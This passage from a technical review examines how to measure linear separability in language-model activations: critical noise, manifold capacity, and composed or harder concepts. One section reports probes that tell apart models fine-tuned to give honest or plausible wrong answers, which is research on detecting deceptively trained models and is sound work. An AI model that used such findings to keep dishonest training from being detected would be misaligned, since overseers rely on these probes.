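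Reblitz-Richardson doesn't treat the remaining twofold difference between late and early layers as real, because RMS normalization equalizes the overall scale of the activations but not the shape of their distribution. A few coordinates with very large values can dominate the RMS. In the Qwen2.5-7B activations from Reblitz-Richardson's methods paper, one coordinate accounts for 59% of the variance. If a probe doesn't use that coordinate, excluding it from the centred RMS would raise the normalized critical noise by 56% without changing the separation. The largest coordinate in OLMo-3 accounts for only 1.4% of the variance, so the problem is more serious when comparing models from different families.

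The paper recommends normalized critical noise for comparisons between layers and raw critical noise for comparisons within a layer, including between checkpoints. The advice on raw values is too broad, because the raw decline in OLMo-2 was measured in the same sixteen layers at successive checkpoints and disappeared after normalization. Raw values are safe for comparing two concepts in the same layer of the same checkpoint. We would normalize in all other cases.

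The larger OLMo-3 7B is a further reason for caution, because its raw mean critical noise rose from 5.3 at step 353,000 to 6.2 at about step 1.4 million, the opposite of the trend in the smaller model. The late layers averaged 10.0 at the end, the highest noise level in that experiment's grid, so their true values may have been much higher.

### Two architectures with the same accuracy

The scale problem is most visible in a comparison between OLMo-2 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same institute. In OLMoE, each layer has 64 small feedforward modules, called experts, and each token uses only eight of them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Output Dilution*, ran the moral probes on both models. Each reached a peak accuracy of 99.0%, or 95 of 96 held-out texts. Mean raw critical noise was 3.81 for OLMo-2 and 0.92 for OLMoE, a 4.2-fold difference. (A figure caption in the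 paper gives 4.25 and 0.84 instead.)

OLMoE's representation is highly redundant. At the layer where the experts do best, a probe on the output of any one of the 64 experts is more than 84% accurate. But in the formula a√k, this large k can't compensate for a very small a. The combined output of a layer's experts varies 74 times less, on average, than the output of OLMo-2's feedforward module. The critical noise differs between the two models by much less than a factor of 74 because the probe reads the whole residual stream, which also carries the output of earlier modules.

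Reblitz-Richardson calls raw critical noise a "scale meter" and concludes that OLMoE's moral encoding is more fragile. That conclusion is correct for a disturbance of fixed absolute size. Only a normalized comparison could show whether OLMoE also separates the two classes less clearly relative to the scale of its activations.

The right unit depends on which disturbance the researcher is concerned about. Rounding errors, for example, are roughly proportional to the numbers being rounded, so a model with smaller activations tends to have smaller errors. They are also very small. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes and tested them on activations computed with different batch sizes and numerical precisions. In 1,392 tests on prompts, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. Rounding matters more when a model is generating text, because it can change which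 words the model produces. For a fixed prompt, a researcher doesn't need a wide margin to guard against rounding errors, and noise with σ = 10 doesn't represent anything that happens in normal use.

### Fine-tuning on three corpora

Reblitz-Richardson also used the test to compare training data, by fine-tuning three models from the step-1,000 checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The narrative model was trained on fables and fairy tales by Aesop, Grimm and Andersen, the declarative model on templated sentences such as "Stealing is wrong", and the control model on Darwin's writing.

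The original analysis used the five-level grid. A later addendum reports a re-run of the experiment that calculated critical noise directly from the margins with the formula above, in raw units and after RMS normalization.

| Measure | Declarative model | Narrative and control models (lower value first) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the best layer | 0.750 | 0.740 and 0.750 |
| Raw critical noise, five-level grid | 5.63 | 6.94 and 7.38 |
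| Raw critical noise, exact | 2.90 | 4.11 and 4.63 |
| Normalized critical noise, exact | 1.37 | 1.75 and 1.87 |

The declarative model has the lowest critical noise in every version. After normalization, its estimated difference from the narrative model is 0.44, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.91. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the declarative model memorised its templates and so came to rely on features with thin margins. Its training loss fell from 5.5 to 1.0, while the losses of the other two models fell by no more than 0.6, which fits the memorisation part of this explanation.

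The paper is inconsistent about scale. Its limitations section says that the comparison needs no normalization because it compares matching layers, and leaves a normalized version to future work. The addendum reports that version and shows that the scales did differ. The declarative model's activations were about 10% smaller on average, and 15–20% smaller in deep layers. The addendum is more reliable here because its claim about scale is measured rather than assumed.

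The addendum goes too far in the other direction when it says that normalization removes about two-thirds of the raw gap. That figure compares a difference of 1.34 in raw units with a difference of 0.44 in RMS units. In relative terms, the declarative model's critical noise is 29–37% lower than the other models' before normalization and 22–27% lower after. Normalization therefore removes only about a quarter of the gap, consistent with a 10% difference in scale.

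In the same addendum, Reblitz-Richardson applied RMS normalization to the five-level results, and the order of the models reversed. The exact calculation showed no reversal, so it came from the coarse grid, which had put most layers at its maximum.

This experiment is the paper's main evidence that noise can separate models that accuracy can't. But the probes score about 0.75, far below the ceiling, so their accuracies had plenty of room to differ and happened to be similar. With 96 held-out texts, 0.740 and 0.750 are 71 and 72 correct answers, each with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A comparison this imprecise could have missed a moderate difference. The accuracies also come from each model's best layer, whereas critical noise is averaged over all sixteen, so the models may have differed in accuracy at other layers.

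The statistical evidence is weak as well. The interval only just excludes zero, and Reblitz-Richardson has not yet repeated the experiment with several random seeds, so we don't know how much two models fine-tuned on the same corpus would differ. Each model was trained for 1,000 steps, but the corpora ranged from 247,000 to 500,000 tokens, so the narrative model went through its texts about eight times and the declarative model about four. We would treat the result as promising but in need of replication.

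### Noise and perfect AUROC in models fine-tuned on wrong answers

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, May 2026) reports perfect scores, which the three-corpus experiment lacks. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five language models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. The "honest" version learned from correct answers to questions in TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark, and the "dishonest" version from plausible wrong ones. Probes then distinguished the activations of the two versions. In four of the five models, AUROC reached 1.000 by layer 3. In the smallest, Pythia-1.4B, it reached 0.9997 at layer 23.

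Zolfaghari first added noise only to the dishonest activations. The table gives the AUROC at σ = 2, the highest level tested.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.610 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.762 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.666 | 0.941 | 0.980 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Gemma-2-2B also stayed at 1.000, apart from one value of 0.9999. Adding noise to only one class makes the probes seem more robust than they are. AUROC depends on the difference between a positive and a negative score, so σ = 2 in one class has the same effect as σ = 1.4 in both.

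In a second version of the test, Zolfaghari added noise to both classes and related AUROC to a signal-to-noise ratio, the distance between the class means relative to the size of the noise. Layers with a ratio above about 16 at σ = 0.1 kept an AUROC above 0.96, and layers with a ratio below 4 generally fell below 0.80. If the ratios and AUROCs refer to the same noise level, the probes did worse than the distances allow, since a ratio of 4 permits an AUROC of up to 0.998 when the noise is normally distributed. This is probably because a probe's direction can differ from the line between the class means, so only part of the distance between them contributes to the margin.

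Layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B is an unusually clear example of a perfect score with little separation between the classes. The probe's AUROC on clean activations is 1.000, but the class means are only about 0.05 apart, while the activations have an average length of about 31. At σ = 0.1, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.51. Even a probe that pointed straight from one class mean to the other would then have an AUROC of at most about 0.64.

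Activation scale probably accounts for some of the differences between models. At the layers where their probes do best, the Gemma-2 models' activations have an average length of 100 to 126, compared with 29 to 31 for Llama and Qwen, so noise with σ = 2 is smaller relative to Gemma's activations. Zolfaghari also rejects the hypothesis that fragility comes from a few coordinates with very large values, because the layer where activations were most concentrated in a few coordinates was among the most fragile. But the hypothesis predicts that result, so the question is still open.

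It's also uncertain what these probes detect. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, so fine-tuning itself evidently leaves a trace. The direction for this trace overlaps little with the honesty direction, but removing it still raised the honesty probes' log loss by 4–23%.

Gemma-2-9B's probe tolerated noise in the activations but not changes in the wording of the questions. Its AUROC on paraphrased questions was about 0.55, although the models in that test may have had different fine-tuning settings.

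## Measuring separability without training a probe

The margin, d′ and critical noise all depend on the direction that a probe found, so they partly reflect how the researcher trained the probe. Manifold capacity avoids this by measuring how many random dimensions it takes to keep two classes linearly separable. It can still vary when every probe scores 1.000, but it measures something different from the margin and has no held-out version.

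### Projecting two clouds onto random dimensions

Each class forms a cloud of activations at a given layer. A random projection replaces each activation's N numbers with n random mixtures of them. If n is close to N, two separable clouds usually stay separable. As n shrinks, the clouds overlap until no hyperplane can separate them. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical dimension as the smallest n at which the clouds remain separable with probability at least 0.5. Capacity is the number of classes divided by the critical dimension, so it is high when a few random dimensions are enough to keep the clouds separable. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, interprets capacity as a measure of how many dimensions a later readout needs.

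The theory comes from neuroscience. The responses of N neurons to a dog seen from every angle and distance form a continuous set of points, or manifold. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) asked how many such manifolds a hyperplane can separate when each has a random label. They defined capacity as the largest such number divided by N. If every manifold shrinks to a point, capacity is 2, which is Cover's limit for single points. If every manifold expands to fill a flat D-dimensional space, capacity falls to 2/(1 + 2D). The capacity of ten-dimensional manifolds is therefore between 0.095 and 2, depending on their size and shape.

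### The cone estimator

Measuring capacity by simulation means drawing many projections at each n and testing each one for separability. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, call this computationally expensive. (Their printed formula also has a slip. It divides the number of classes by the summed probabilities of separability, which would give well-separated classes a low capacity. The sum should run over the probabilities of failure.)

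Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a faster method from Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*. It has four steps:

1. Multiply each activation xᵢ by its label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1, to get the signed points.
2. Form the cone V of the signed points, which contains every sum of them with weights of zero or more.
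3. Draw a vector t of N independent standard normal numbers and find the point in V closest to t, written Π_V(t). This is a least-squares problem with non-negative weights.
4. Average the squared length of Π_V(t) over many draws of t.

The average is N*, and the capacity of two classes is α = 2/N*.

A hyperplane through the origin separates the classes if some w has a positive product with every signed point. Projecting to n dimensions erases a random subspace of N − n dimensions. If this subspace contains a nonzero vector from the cone of non-negative combinations of the signed points, that vector becomes zero after the projection. No w can then have a positive product with every projected point, so separability is lost. In *Living on the edge*, Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) proved that the subspace almost certainly meets the cone only at zero if n is well above N*, and almost certainly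 contains a nonzero vector from it if n is well below. The transition spans about √N dimensions.

Two extreme cases show how much N* can vary between perfectly separable sets.

- **All signed points on one ray.** Suppose every positive activation points in direction v and every negative one in the opposite direction. The closest point to t on the ray has length v·t if this is positive, and zero otherwise. The square of v·t averages 1, and half the draws contribute nothing, so N* = 1/2 and capacity is 4.
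- **D signed points at right angles.** Each point contributes its own independent 1/2, so N* = D/2. With 256 points, N* is 128 and capacity is 0.016.

Adding points can only enlarge the cone, and Amelunxen and colleagues show that a larger cone never has a smaller N*. Any cone contains at least one ray, so 4 is the highest possible capacity for two classes. (One random dimension is already enough in that case. N* is an average, so it can be less than 1.)

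The estimate also needs more draws when the classes are well separated. With 100 draws, the standard error of N* is about 1.8 (1.4%) for the 256 orthogonal points and 0.11 (22%) for the single ray.

### The origin, the number of prompts and the baseline

Multiplying an activation by a positive number doesn't change the cone, so capacity doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, unlike the raw margin and raw critical noise. Capacity is also fairly insensitive to a single coordinate with very large values, since including that coordinate raises N* by at most 1.

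The location of the origin does matter, because the estimator has no constant b. Suppose the two class means lie one unit on either side of the origin, with no spread within the classes. Capacity is then 4. If all activations move ten units at right angles to the line between the means, the classes stay just as far apart, but the signed points form a wedge with an angle of 169°. For a wedge with angle θ in radians, N* is 1/2 + θ/π, so N* rises to 1.44 and capacity falls to 1.39.

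If the shift runs along the line between the means, both classes end up on the same side of the origin. No hyperplane through the origin can separate them, although an ordinary probe with a constant b can. The formula still gives an N* of 1 and a capacity of 2. A researcher should first subtract the mean activation and check that the centred classes are separable, because a finite N* doesn't prove that they are.

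Capacity also depends on the number of prompts. For D activations in general position, with D no larger than the number of dimensions, Cover's count implies that N* averages exactly D/2 over all labelings. The baseline capacity for random labels is therefore 0.063 with 64 prompts and 0.016 with 256, so capacities are comparable only if they come from the same number of prompts.

Near-copies among the prompts can make this baseline misleading. Suppose 256 prompts consist of 64 groups of four near-copies, and each group has a random label. The cone is then close to the cone for 64 points, so N* is about 32 and capacity is four times the baseline, even though the labels are random. Permuting the labels by group instead of by prompt corrects the comparison.

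Representations A and B from the earlier examples are ordinary cases, with class means 6 and 3 standard deviations from the boundary. With 256 prompts and equal noise in all 1,152 dimensions, a large-sample approximation gives an N* of about 50 for A, 85 for B and 128 for random labels. The capacities are 0.040, 0.024 and 0.016, so A has a higher capacity than B as well as a larger margin. But if B's noise were confined to ten dimensions, its N* could not exceed 10. Its capacity would then be at least 0.2, which is five times A's, even though its average margin would be half of A's.

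### Capacity compared with the maximum margin

The maximum margin depends on the training points closest to the boundary, whereas capacity averages over many directions. A third set of signed points, in the table's middle row, shows this difference. It has 255 identical points and one at an angle of 175° to them, as might happen if a prompt were mislabeled. All 256 points have length 1.

| Signed points | Maximum margin | N* | Capacity |
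|---|---|---|---|
| All on one ray | 1.000 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 255 together, one almost opposite | 0.044 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 256 at right angles | 0.063 | 128 | 0.016 |

One unusual prompt reduces the margin below that of the orthogonal points, which have nothing in common. Capacity also falls, but it is still 87 times higher than for the orthogonal points.

*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* calls the margin a worst-case measure, and *Diagnosing Generalization Failures* calls the SVM a best-case one. Both are correct, because the maximum margin is the distance from the boundary to the closest point (the worst case), using the boundary that makes this distance largest (the best case). *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* notes that capacity doesn't describe the best decoder with access to all neurons. Capacity therefore shouldn't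 replace the margin if the question is how far the activations lie from a particular boundary.

Capacity can also help explain why separability changed. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* approximates it as

α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D

where R is the radius of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is the cloud's effective dimension. If R = 1 and D = 10, capacity is 0.2. Halving the radius raises it to 0.5, and halving the dimension raises it to 0.4. In synthetic tests with two clouds of 200 points each in 1,000 dimensions, *Two Speeds of Learning* shows that the critical dimension also rises when the clouds' centres or their main directions of variation are more closely aligned.

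More compact classes aren't always better. Other things equal, a lower effective dimension means a higher capacity. But *Diagnosing Generalization Failures* compares image classifiers with nearly identical accuracy on familiar classes and finds that a lower effective dimension predicts worse performance when a new probe has to separate unfamiliar classes.

The main drawback of capacity is that it isn't tested on held-out data. Chun and colleagues count this as an advantage, because having no train-test split removes a source of variation between probes. But the estimator uses the label of every prompt, so it measures the separability of those prompts only. A researcher still needs to test a probe on held-out prompts to show that the separation extends to new ones.

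Published capacity values can also differ because papers define capacity differently. For two single points at right angles, the cone formula gives a capacity of 2. The formula in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures* projects onto the whole plane through the points and the origin, so it gives 1.

### Capacity during step-by-step reasoning

Chun and colleagues used capacity to follow intermediate results while a language model works through a problem in writing. Their first task was to evaluate 256 nested logical expressions with 31 operations each. A shorter example is "((True and False) or (True xor True))". The main model, the open-weight Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, answered 99% correctly (254 of 256) when it wrote out the steps, but only 59% when it had to answer immediately.

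The prompt required the model to write a header, a line with the logic and a line with the result for each operation, so all 256 answers had matching positions. At each position, Chun and colleagues grouped the activations by whether the correct value of one operation was true or false, then computed the capacity of the two groups.

At layer 20, the capacity for an operation peaked just before the model wrote that operation's result, then quickly returned to near the random baseline. It peaked again, less strongly, when a later operation required the result. The rise began in layers 13 to 15 and reached all layers by the token before the result. Afterwards, early layers kept some of the increase, while deeper layers lost it.

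The second task was closer to ordinary text. The model read a paragraph about an applicant, decided whether the person met criteria for age, income, credit score and savings, and combined these decisions into a final one. Ministral got all 256 cases right, and capacity rose and fell in the same way. The pattern held when the model could write its reasoning more freely, although accuracy on the final answer fell to 83%. It also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b on the logic task and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the freer version of the eligibility task. Two of these replications are weak, because gpt-oss-20b got every step right in only 170 of 256 expressions and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in only 111 of 256 eligibility cases.

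Chun and colleagues also trained probes on Ministral's activations for the logic task. Probe accuracy stayed above 90% while the model computed the next two operations, although capacity had already dropped to near the baseline. They interpret high probe accuracy as "retention", meaning that the model still encodes the value, and high capacity as "readiness", meaning that the value is arranged for use in the current computation. On this account, the model clears its workspace after each step so that old results don't interfere with new ones.

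### Retained or ready for use?

The contrast between capacity and accuracy is weaker evidence for two states than it appears, because the probes' accuracy was close to perfect but not perfect. If scores are normally distributed, a fall in accuracy from 99% to 90% corresponds to a fall in d′ from 4.7 to 2.6. Capacity may be a more sensitive measure of the same loss of separation.

Capacity also reaches a floor once the classes overlap. Suppose 256 activations vary in only ten dimensions and the best probe mislabels 10% of them. The signed points then surround the origin, the cone fills the whole ten-dimensional space, and N* is 10, the same as with random labels. So capacity is at its baseline while the probe is 90% accurate, even though there is no second state of information. This is a limiting case, because real activations vary at least slightly in many more directions. It may be relevant,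 though, because Chun and colleagues estimate the dimensionality of Ministral's activations at about ten throughout the reasoning.

The image of the model clearing a workspace could also mislead, because each token has its own activation and the fall in capacity compares different activations at successive positions. The earlier activation keeps its high capacity, and later tokens can still retrieve information from that position through attention. Chun and colleagues do have some evidence for a change in direction, since the best separating directions for a value when the model computes it and when it uses it later are nearly at right angles.

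They tested whether the second peak appeared simply because the model was about to write the earlier values again. They changed the prompt so that the model left those values out, and in a stricter version the model replaced the entire logic line with asterisks. The capacity of the earlier values still rose. This is good evidence that the model retrieves the values internally, but it doesn't show that their higher capacity helps the model compute the next result.

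Two correlations are similarly limited. For operations that feed directly into the current one, capacity correlates with how much the model attends to their earlier results (r = 0.723). Chun and colleagues suggest that the model attends more to values because they are still separable. But they measure capacity at the end of the current step, so attention may have made the values separable by copying them there. In the stricter version, capacity also correlates with the model's accuracy. The labels are the correct values, so when the model computes a wrong value, the activation probably falls in the wrong group and lowers capacity. To show that readiness matters, one would have to reduce the separation and measure the effect on the answer.

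### Directional linear separability

Wei and colleagues' half-space measure, the directional linear separability measure (D-LSM), is 1 for any separable classes, so it can't compare representations that all separate the classes perfectly.

When accuracy is below 100%, D-LSM can show an asymmetry between the classes that accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose two classes have 100 points each, and one point of class A lies in the middle of class B's cloud. A good probe labels 199 of the 200 points correctly. A half-space that contains all of A must include the stray point and therefore about half of B, so D-LSM is about 0.5 in that direction. A half-space that contains all of B needs to include only one point of A, so D-LSM is 0.99 in the other direction.

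Wei and colleagues estimate D-LSM by searching for a suitable half-space, which in practice amounts to training a linear probe with an unusual objective. The search gives a lower bound, so an estimate of 1 proves that the sampled points are separable, but a lower estimate may only mean that the search missed a better half-space.

The experiments concern changes below the ceiling. In one controlled setting, a nonlinear step of the kind used in neural networks raised D-LSM from 0.6 to 0.975. The experiments also applied the estimator to image models, but not to language models.

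## Testing harder and composed concepts

Adding noise disturbs the activations and measuring capacity projects them onto fewer dimensions, but both tests keep the prompts and labels on which the probe scored perfectly. A researcher can instead change the task until the probe makes mistakes, so that accuracy varies between layers again. Leung suggests using a harder or noisier composed concept, but a concept that combines two others may still be easy to separate.

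### The geometry of XOR

Suppose a layer's activations form four clusters, one for each combination of adjective and negation. The first coordinate is +1 if the adjective is positive and −1 if it is negative. The second is +1 if the prompt contains a negation and −1 if it doesn't. As in the earlier example of a square's corners, no line in this plane separates the two XOR classes. A line can put at most three of the four clusters on the correct side, for an accuracy of 0.75.

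Now add a third coordinate, equal to c times the product of the first two, where c is any positive number.

| Prompt | Cluster centre | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | (1, −1, −c) | positive |
| "not terrible" | (−1, 1, −c) | positive |
| "not wonderful" | (1, 1, c) | negative |
| "terrible" | (−1, −1, c) | negative |

The plane where the third coordinate is zero separates the classes however small c is, and every cluster centre lies exactly c from it. No other plane has a wider margin, because the class means lie at (0, 0, −c) and (0, 0, c), and the margin can't exceed half the distance between them. By the same argument, the adjective and the negation each have a margin of 1, whatever c is.

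Accuracy depends on c relative to the spread of the clusters. If each cluster is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 perpendicular to the boundary, the accuracy for XOR is Φ(c/0.1).

| c (the XOR margin) | d′ for XOR | Accuracy for XOR | Accuracy for the adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
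| 0.05 | 1 | 0.691 | 1.000 |

Composition therefore lowers accuracy only if the product's coordinate, c, is small compared with the spread of the clusters. With c = 0.5 and a spread of 0.25, accuracy is again 0.977. Leung's probe for negated sentiment made no mistakes from layer 8 on, but 64 correct answers only show that c is at least about 1.7 times the spread there.

An accuracy of 0.75 is a useful baseline for any XOR experiment, since a probe can reach it without a product coordinate. Logistic regression often does worse because the four balanced clusters pull its weights in directions that cancel out, and Leung's probe scored 0.500 on the input embedding. A probe that uses only the adjective and the negation could still reach the 0.73 that Leung's probe scored at layer 4. The 0.88 at layer 5 is the first score that such a probe would rarely reach by luck.

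### XORs with no obvious use

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that language models often make the XOR of two features linearly readable even when they have no obvious use for it. If so, a composed label like XOR may be easier to probe than it seems. Sam Marks ran experiments meant to disprove Shah's suggestion and reported the results in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*.

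Marks used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated ones, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." Half of all the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The probes read the activation at the final full stop in layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. One label was the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*", which has no natural meaning. Probes for this label and for every other XOR that Marks tried were still perfect or nearly perfect on held-out statements. Marks concluded that Shah had been right.

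The result depends on what the model learned in training. When Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, probes could still detect the name and the negation, but the XOR probe's accuracy no longer exceeded 75%. The result also doesn't hold in every model. One commenter got over 90% on each of two simple features in a different model but at most 75% on their XOR. Another reported that XOR probes on Pythia-70M, a very small model, exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one training checkpoint.

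In LLaMA-2-13B, the XOR seems to have a small coordinate. Marks computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The negation appeared in the first component and the name in the third, but the XOR was visible only from about the sixth. A commenter called Hoagy suggested that the model may compute each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, and that a probe can use any systematic difference to detect the XOR. Hoagy notes that the points should then lie close to the boundary, and suggests measuring the distance, which corresponds to c in the example above. We would learn much more about these XORs from that measurement than from another perfect accuracy.

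A product coordinate can also reduce the margin of a simple concept when the prompts change. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the adjective only on prompts without a negation. In these prompts, the third coordinate is always −c times the first, so the probe gives it some weight. The margin on similar prompts is √(1 + c²), but on prompts with a negation it is

(1 − c²)/√(1 + c²)

If c = 1, this is zero and the probe is right half the time, the case that worried Marks. If c = 0.5, the margin falls from 1.12 to 0.67. With a spread of 0.1, accuracy is still 1.000, so the 40% loss of margin would not show up in the accuracy. Shah argues similarly in a reply that a strong simple feature can outweigh its XOR, leaving every example correctly classified but with slightly less confidence.

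Marks also tested this kind of transfer with probes for whether a statement is true. A probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on those beginning with "Bob:", but a probe trained on statements without a negation worked less well on negated ones. Transfer tests are worth running even if accuracy doesn't drop, if the researcher also computes the margins on the new prompts.

### Composed moral sentences in OLMo-2 1B

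Reblitz-Richardson built a composed dataset that did take a probe off the ceiling. The moral pairs in the noise experiments differ in one loaded word, such as "betrayed" or "greeted". The 200 composed pairs keep the action the same and change one or two milder words, and fall into four groups of 50:

- **Motive:** someone lies to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother.
- **Target:** someone gives the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger.
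- **Consequence:** someone keeps a secret to keep a sister "safe" or "hurt".
- **Role:** a judge accepts a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner.

A list of 47 banned words excludes strong terms such as "murder" and "torture". The two sentences in a pair must also share at least 60% of their content words, which took about five rounds of rewriting.

| Classifier | Single-word pairs | Composed pairs |
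|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Probe, average over all layers at step 36,000 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The word-only classifier uses only the words that a sentence contains. The probe outperforms it by 10 points on the single-word pairs and 14 on the composed ones. Much of the difference in difficulty between the two datasets therefore comes from how much the words alone reveal.

In a stricter test, Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe and the word-only classifier on three of the groups and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. At the end of OLMo-2's training, the probe scored 0.848 on average and the word-only classifier 0.598. This is good evidence that the probe learned more than a list of words. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model reads moral value from context, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

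In three of the four examples above, the morally better sentence also has the more pleasant word ("protect", "safe" and "innocent"). Pleasant words have similar embeddings, so a probe could transfer between groups by detecting them, without combining the word with the action. A word-only classifier can't transfer this way because it treats "safe" and "protect" as unrelated. A probe on the input embedding would be a fairer baseline, as it was for Leung. Pleasantness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since in the "hungry" and "wealthy" example the better sentence has the less pleasant word, and the composed label is easiest to read in the middle layers, 8 to 10 of 16.

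Reblitz-Richardson also suggests that 0.77 may be a limit of the probe rather than the model. A probe for grammatical errors levelled off at 0.77 too, and averaging the activations of all tokens discards much of the word-order information. But the transfer test already gave 0.83 at step 36,000, so 0.77 can't be a fixed limit for such probes. The 0.77 figure is an average over all sixteen layers, including those that encode the label less well.

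On the composed pairs, transfer accuracy rose from 0.55 before training to about 0.82 at step 9,000 and then barely changed up to step 36,000. A similar plateau on the single-word pairs could have been due to the accuracy ceiling, but here accuracy still had plenty of room to rise. The plateau agrees with the lack of decline in critical noise on these pairs after RMS normalization.

### Finer contrasts

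Another way to make a concept harder is to choose examples that differ less. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026), a study from the University of Manchester, does this for concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive. It uses human ratings to build four tasks for models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. One task contrasts very abstract words with very concrete ones. The other three make finer distinctions at the abstract end, middle and concrete end of the scale.

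In shallow layers, probes already reached high accuracy on the extreme contrast. Among the finer distinctions, those in the middle of the scale were easiest and those at the abstract end were hardest, and this order was stable. Across models, accuracy rose quickly in early layers, peaked in the middle and declined later. Probes could therefore detect a signal, but the task was hard enough for accuracy to show a peak.

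The ranking of the finer tasks is also a warning that a step on a human rating scale needn't correspond to a fixed distance in the activations. Moreover, fine distinctions are more likely to contain wrong labels. If a fraction q of the labels is wrong at random, a true accuracy of a becomes

a(1 − 2q) + q

If 10% of the labels are wrong (q = 0.1), a flawless probe would score only 0.90. Label errors cause this drop, though it looks like a thinner margin. Researchers should check how well human raters agree on each task before they attribute a lower score to the model.

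Some contrasts that look difficult are easy for probes. *Calibrated concept profiles* includes one between two roles of the same token in Python code, such as *for* at the start of a loop and *for* inside a comprehension, a compact expression that builds a list or similar object. Since the token is the same, a probe can't use its identity to tell the roles apart. Probes on the untrained model scored only 0.68 to 0.75, but from the first trained checkpoint their median accuracy was 0.999, which is at the ceiling, as it was for the original contrast.

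Python's grammar probably explains this. A loop's *for* begins a statement, whereas a comprehension's *for* follows an expression inside brackets, so the preceding tokens usually identify the role. Distinguishing the roles also helps a model predict code, because different text follows each one. Wilam found that the neurons that respond most strongly to the two roles overlap by only about 25%, compared with 87% for two sets of prompts with the same role. The important factor is the distance in the activations, which a researcher can check with a small pilot before building a full dataset.

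### Difficulty that comes from the dataset

Only six of the 17 concepts in Agarwal's *POOLBENCH* left useful room for performance to differ between ways of combining token activations. Six others were close to the ceiling, and Agarwal describes the remaining five as near chance.

Much of this pattern comes from how Agarwal built the dataset. For five of the six easiest concepts, the positive and negative passages come from different collections. For example, the academic passages are scientific abstracts and the non-academic ones are Reddit posts. These differ in topic, vocabulary and formatting as well as tone, so a high score isn't strong evidence that a model represents academic tone itself.

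The five hardest concepts all use rewritten passages instead. For causation, Agarwal removed explicit causal connectives and kept the rest of the passage. The two versions can differ by only a few words in 300 to 500 tokens, so the change barely affects the averaged activations. Rewriting controls for topic much better, but it can make the contrast too weak to measure.

Four of the five hard concepts had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.41, which is too low to be explained by chance. With 700 passages per class, random scores would give an AUROC of 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.015. A likely cause is that cross-validation put the two versions of a passage in different folds. The activations have about 4,000 dimensions and there are only about 1,400 passages, so a probe can memorise its training set. It would then tend to give a held-out passage the label of the other, nearly identical version,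 which is always the wrong label.

Agarwal concludes that the models don't represent these concepts well enough at the chosen layer for any way of combining tokens to help. A gradient-based reference method did no better, but it would have the same problem if it used the same splits. We would repeat the test with both versions of each passage on the same side of the split before accepting that conclusion. Scores well below chance usually mean that the test is flawed, so researchers should watch for them when making a task harder.

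### Distractors and paraphrases

Adding irrelevant text to an example makes it harder to classify without changing its label. A review that calls a film wonderful is still positive if it also describes the cinema's car park. Unlike noise added to stored activations, the added text passes through the whole model, so the test measures both how well the model preserves the concept and how far the activations are from the probe's boundary.

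With mean pooling, we can estimate how much text to add. Suppose a concept changes the activations of a fixed number of tokens, and the other tokens contribute independent noise. In a prompt of n tokens, the concept's contribution to the average is proportional to 1/n and the noise is proportional to 1/√n. So d′ is proportional to 1/√n, and quadrupling the length halves it. A layer with a d′ of 6 on ten-token prompts would have 3 at 40 tokens and 1.5 at 160. Its accuracy would fall from 0.999 to 0.933 and then 0.773.

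Real models may not follow this rule, because attention can copy the concept to later tokens, including the distractors. If d′ falls more slowly than predicted, the model is probably spreading the concept through the prompt. The researcher should use the same distractors for both classes, so that the added text doesn't reveal the label, and reserve some distractors for testing.

Paraphrases change how a prompt expresses the concept instead of how much other text surrounds it. They can reveal a dependence on wording that noise tests miss, as they may have done for Gemma-2-9B's honesty probe. The degree of paraphrasing is harder to grade than the amount of added text, because there is no obvious measure of how far apart two sentences are. A person also has to check that each paraphrase keeps the original label. Reblitz-Richardson leaves paraphrase tests of the moral probes to future work.

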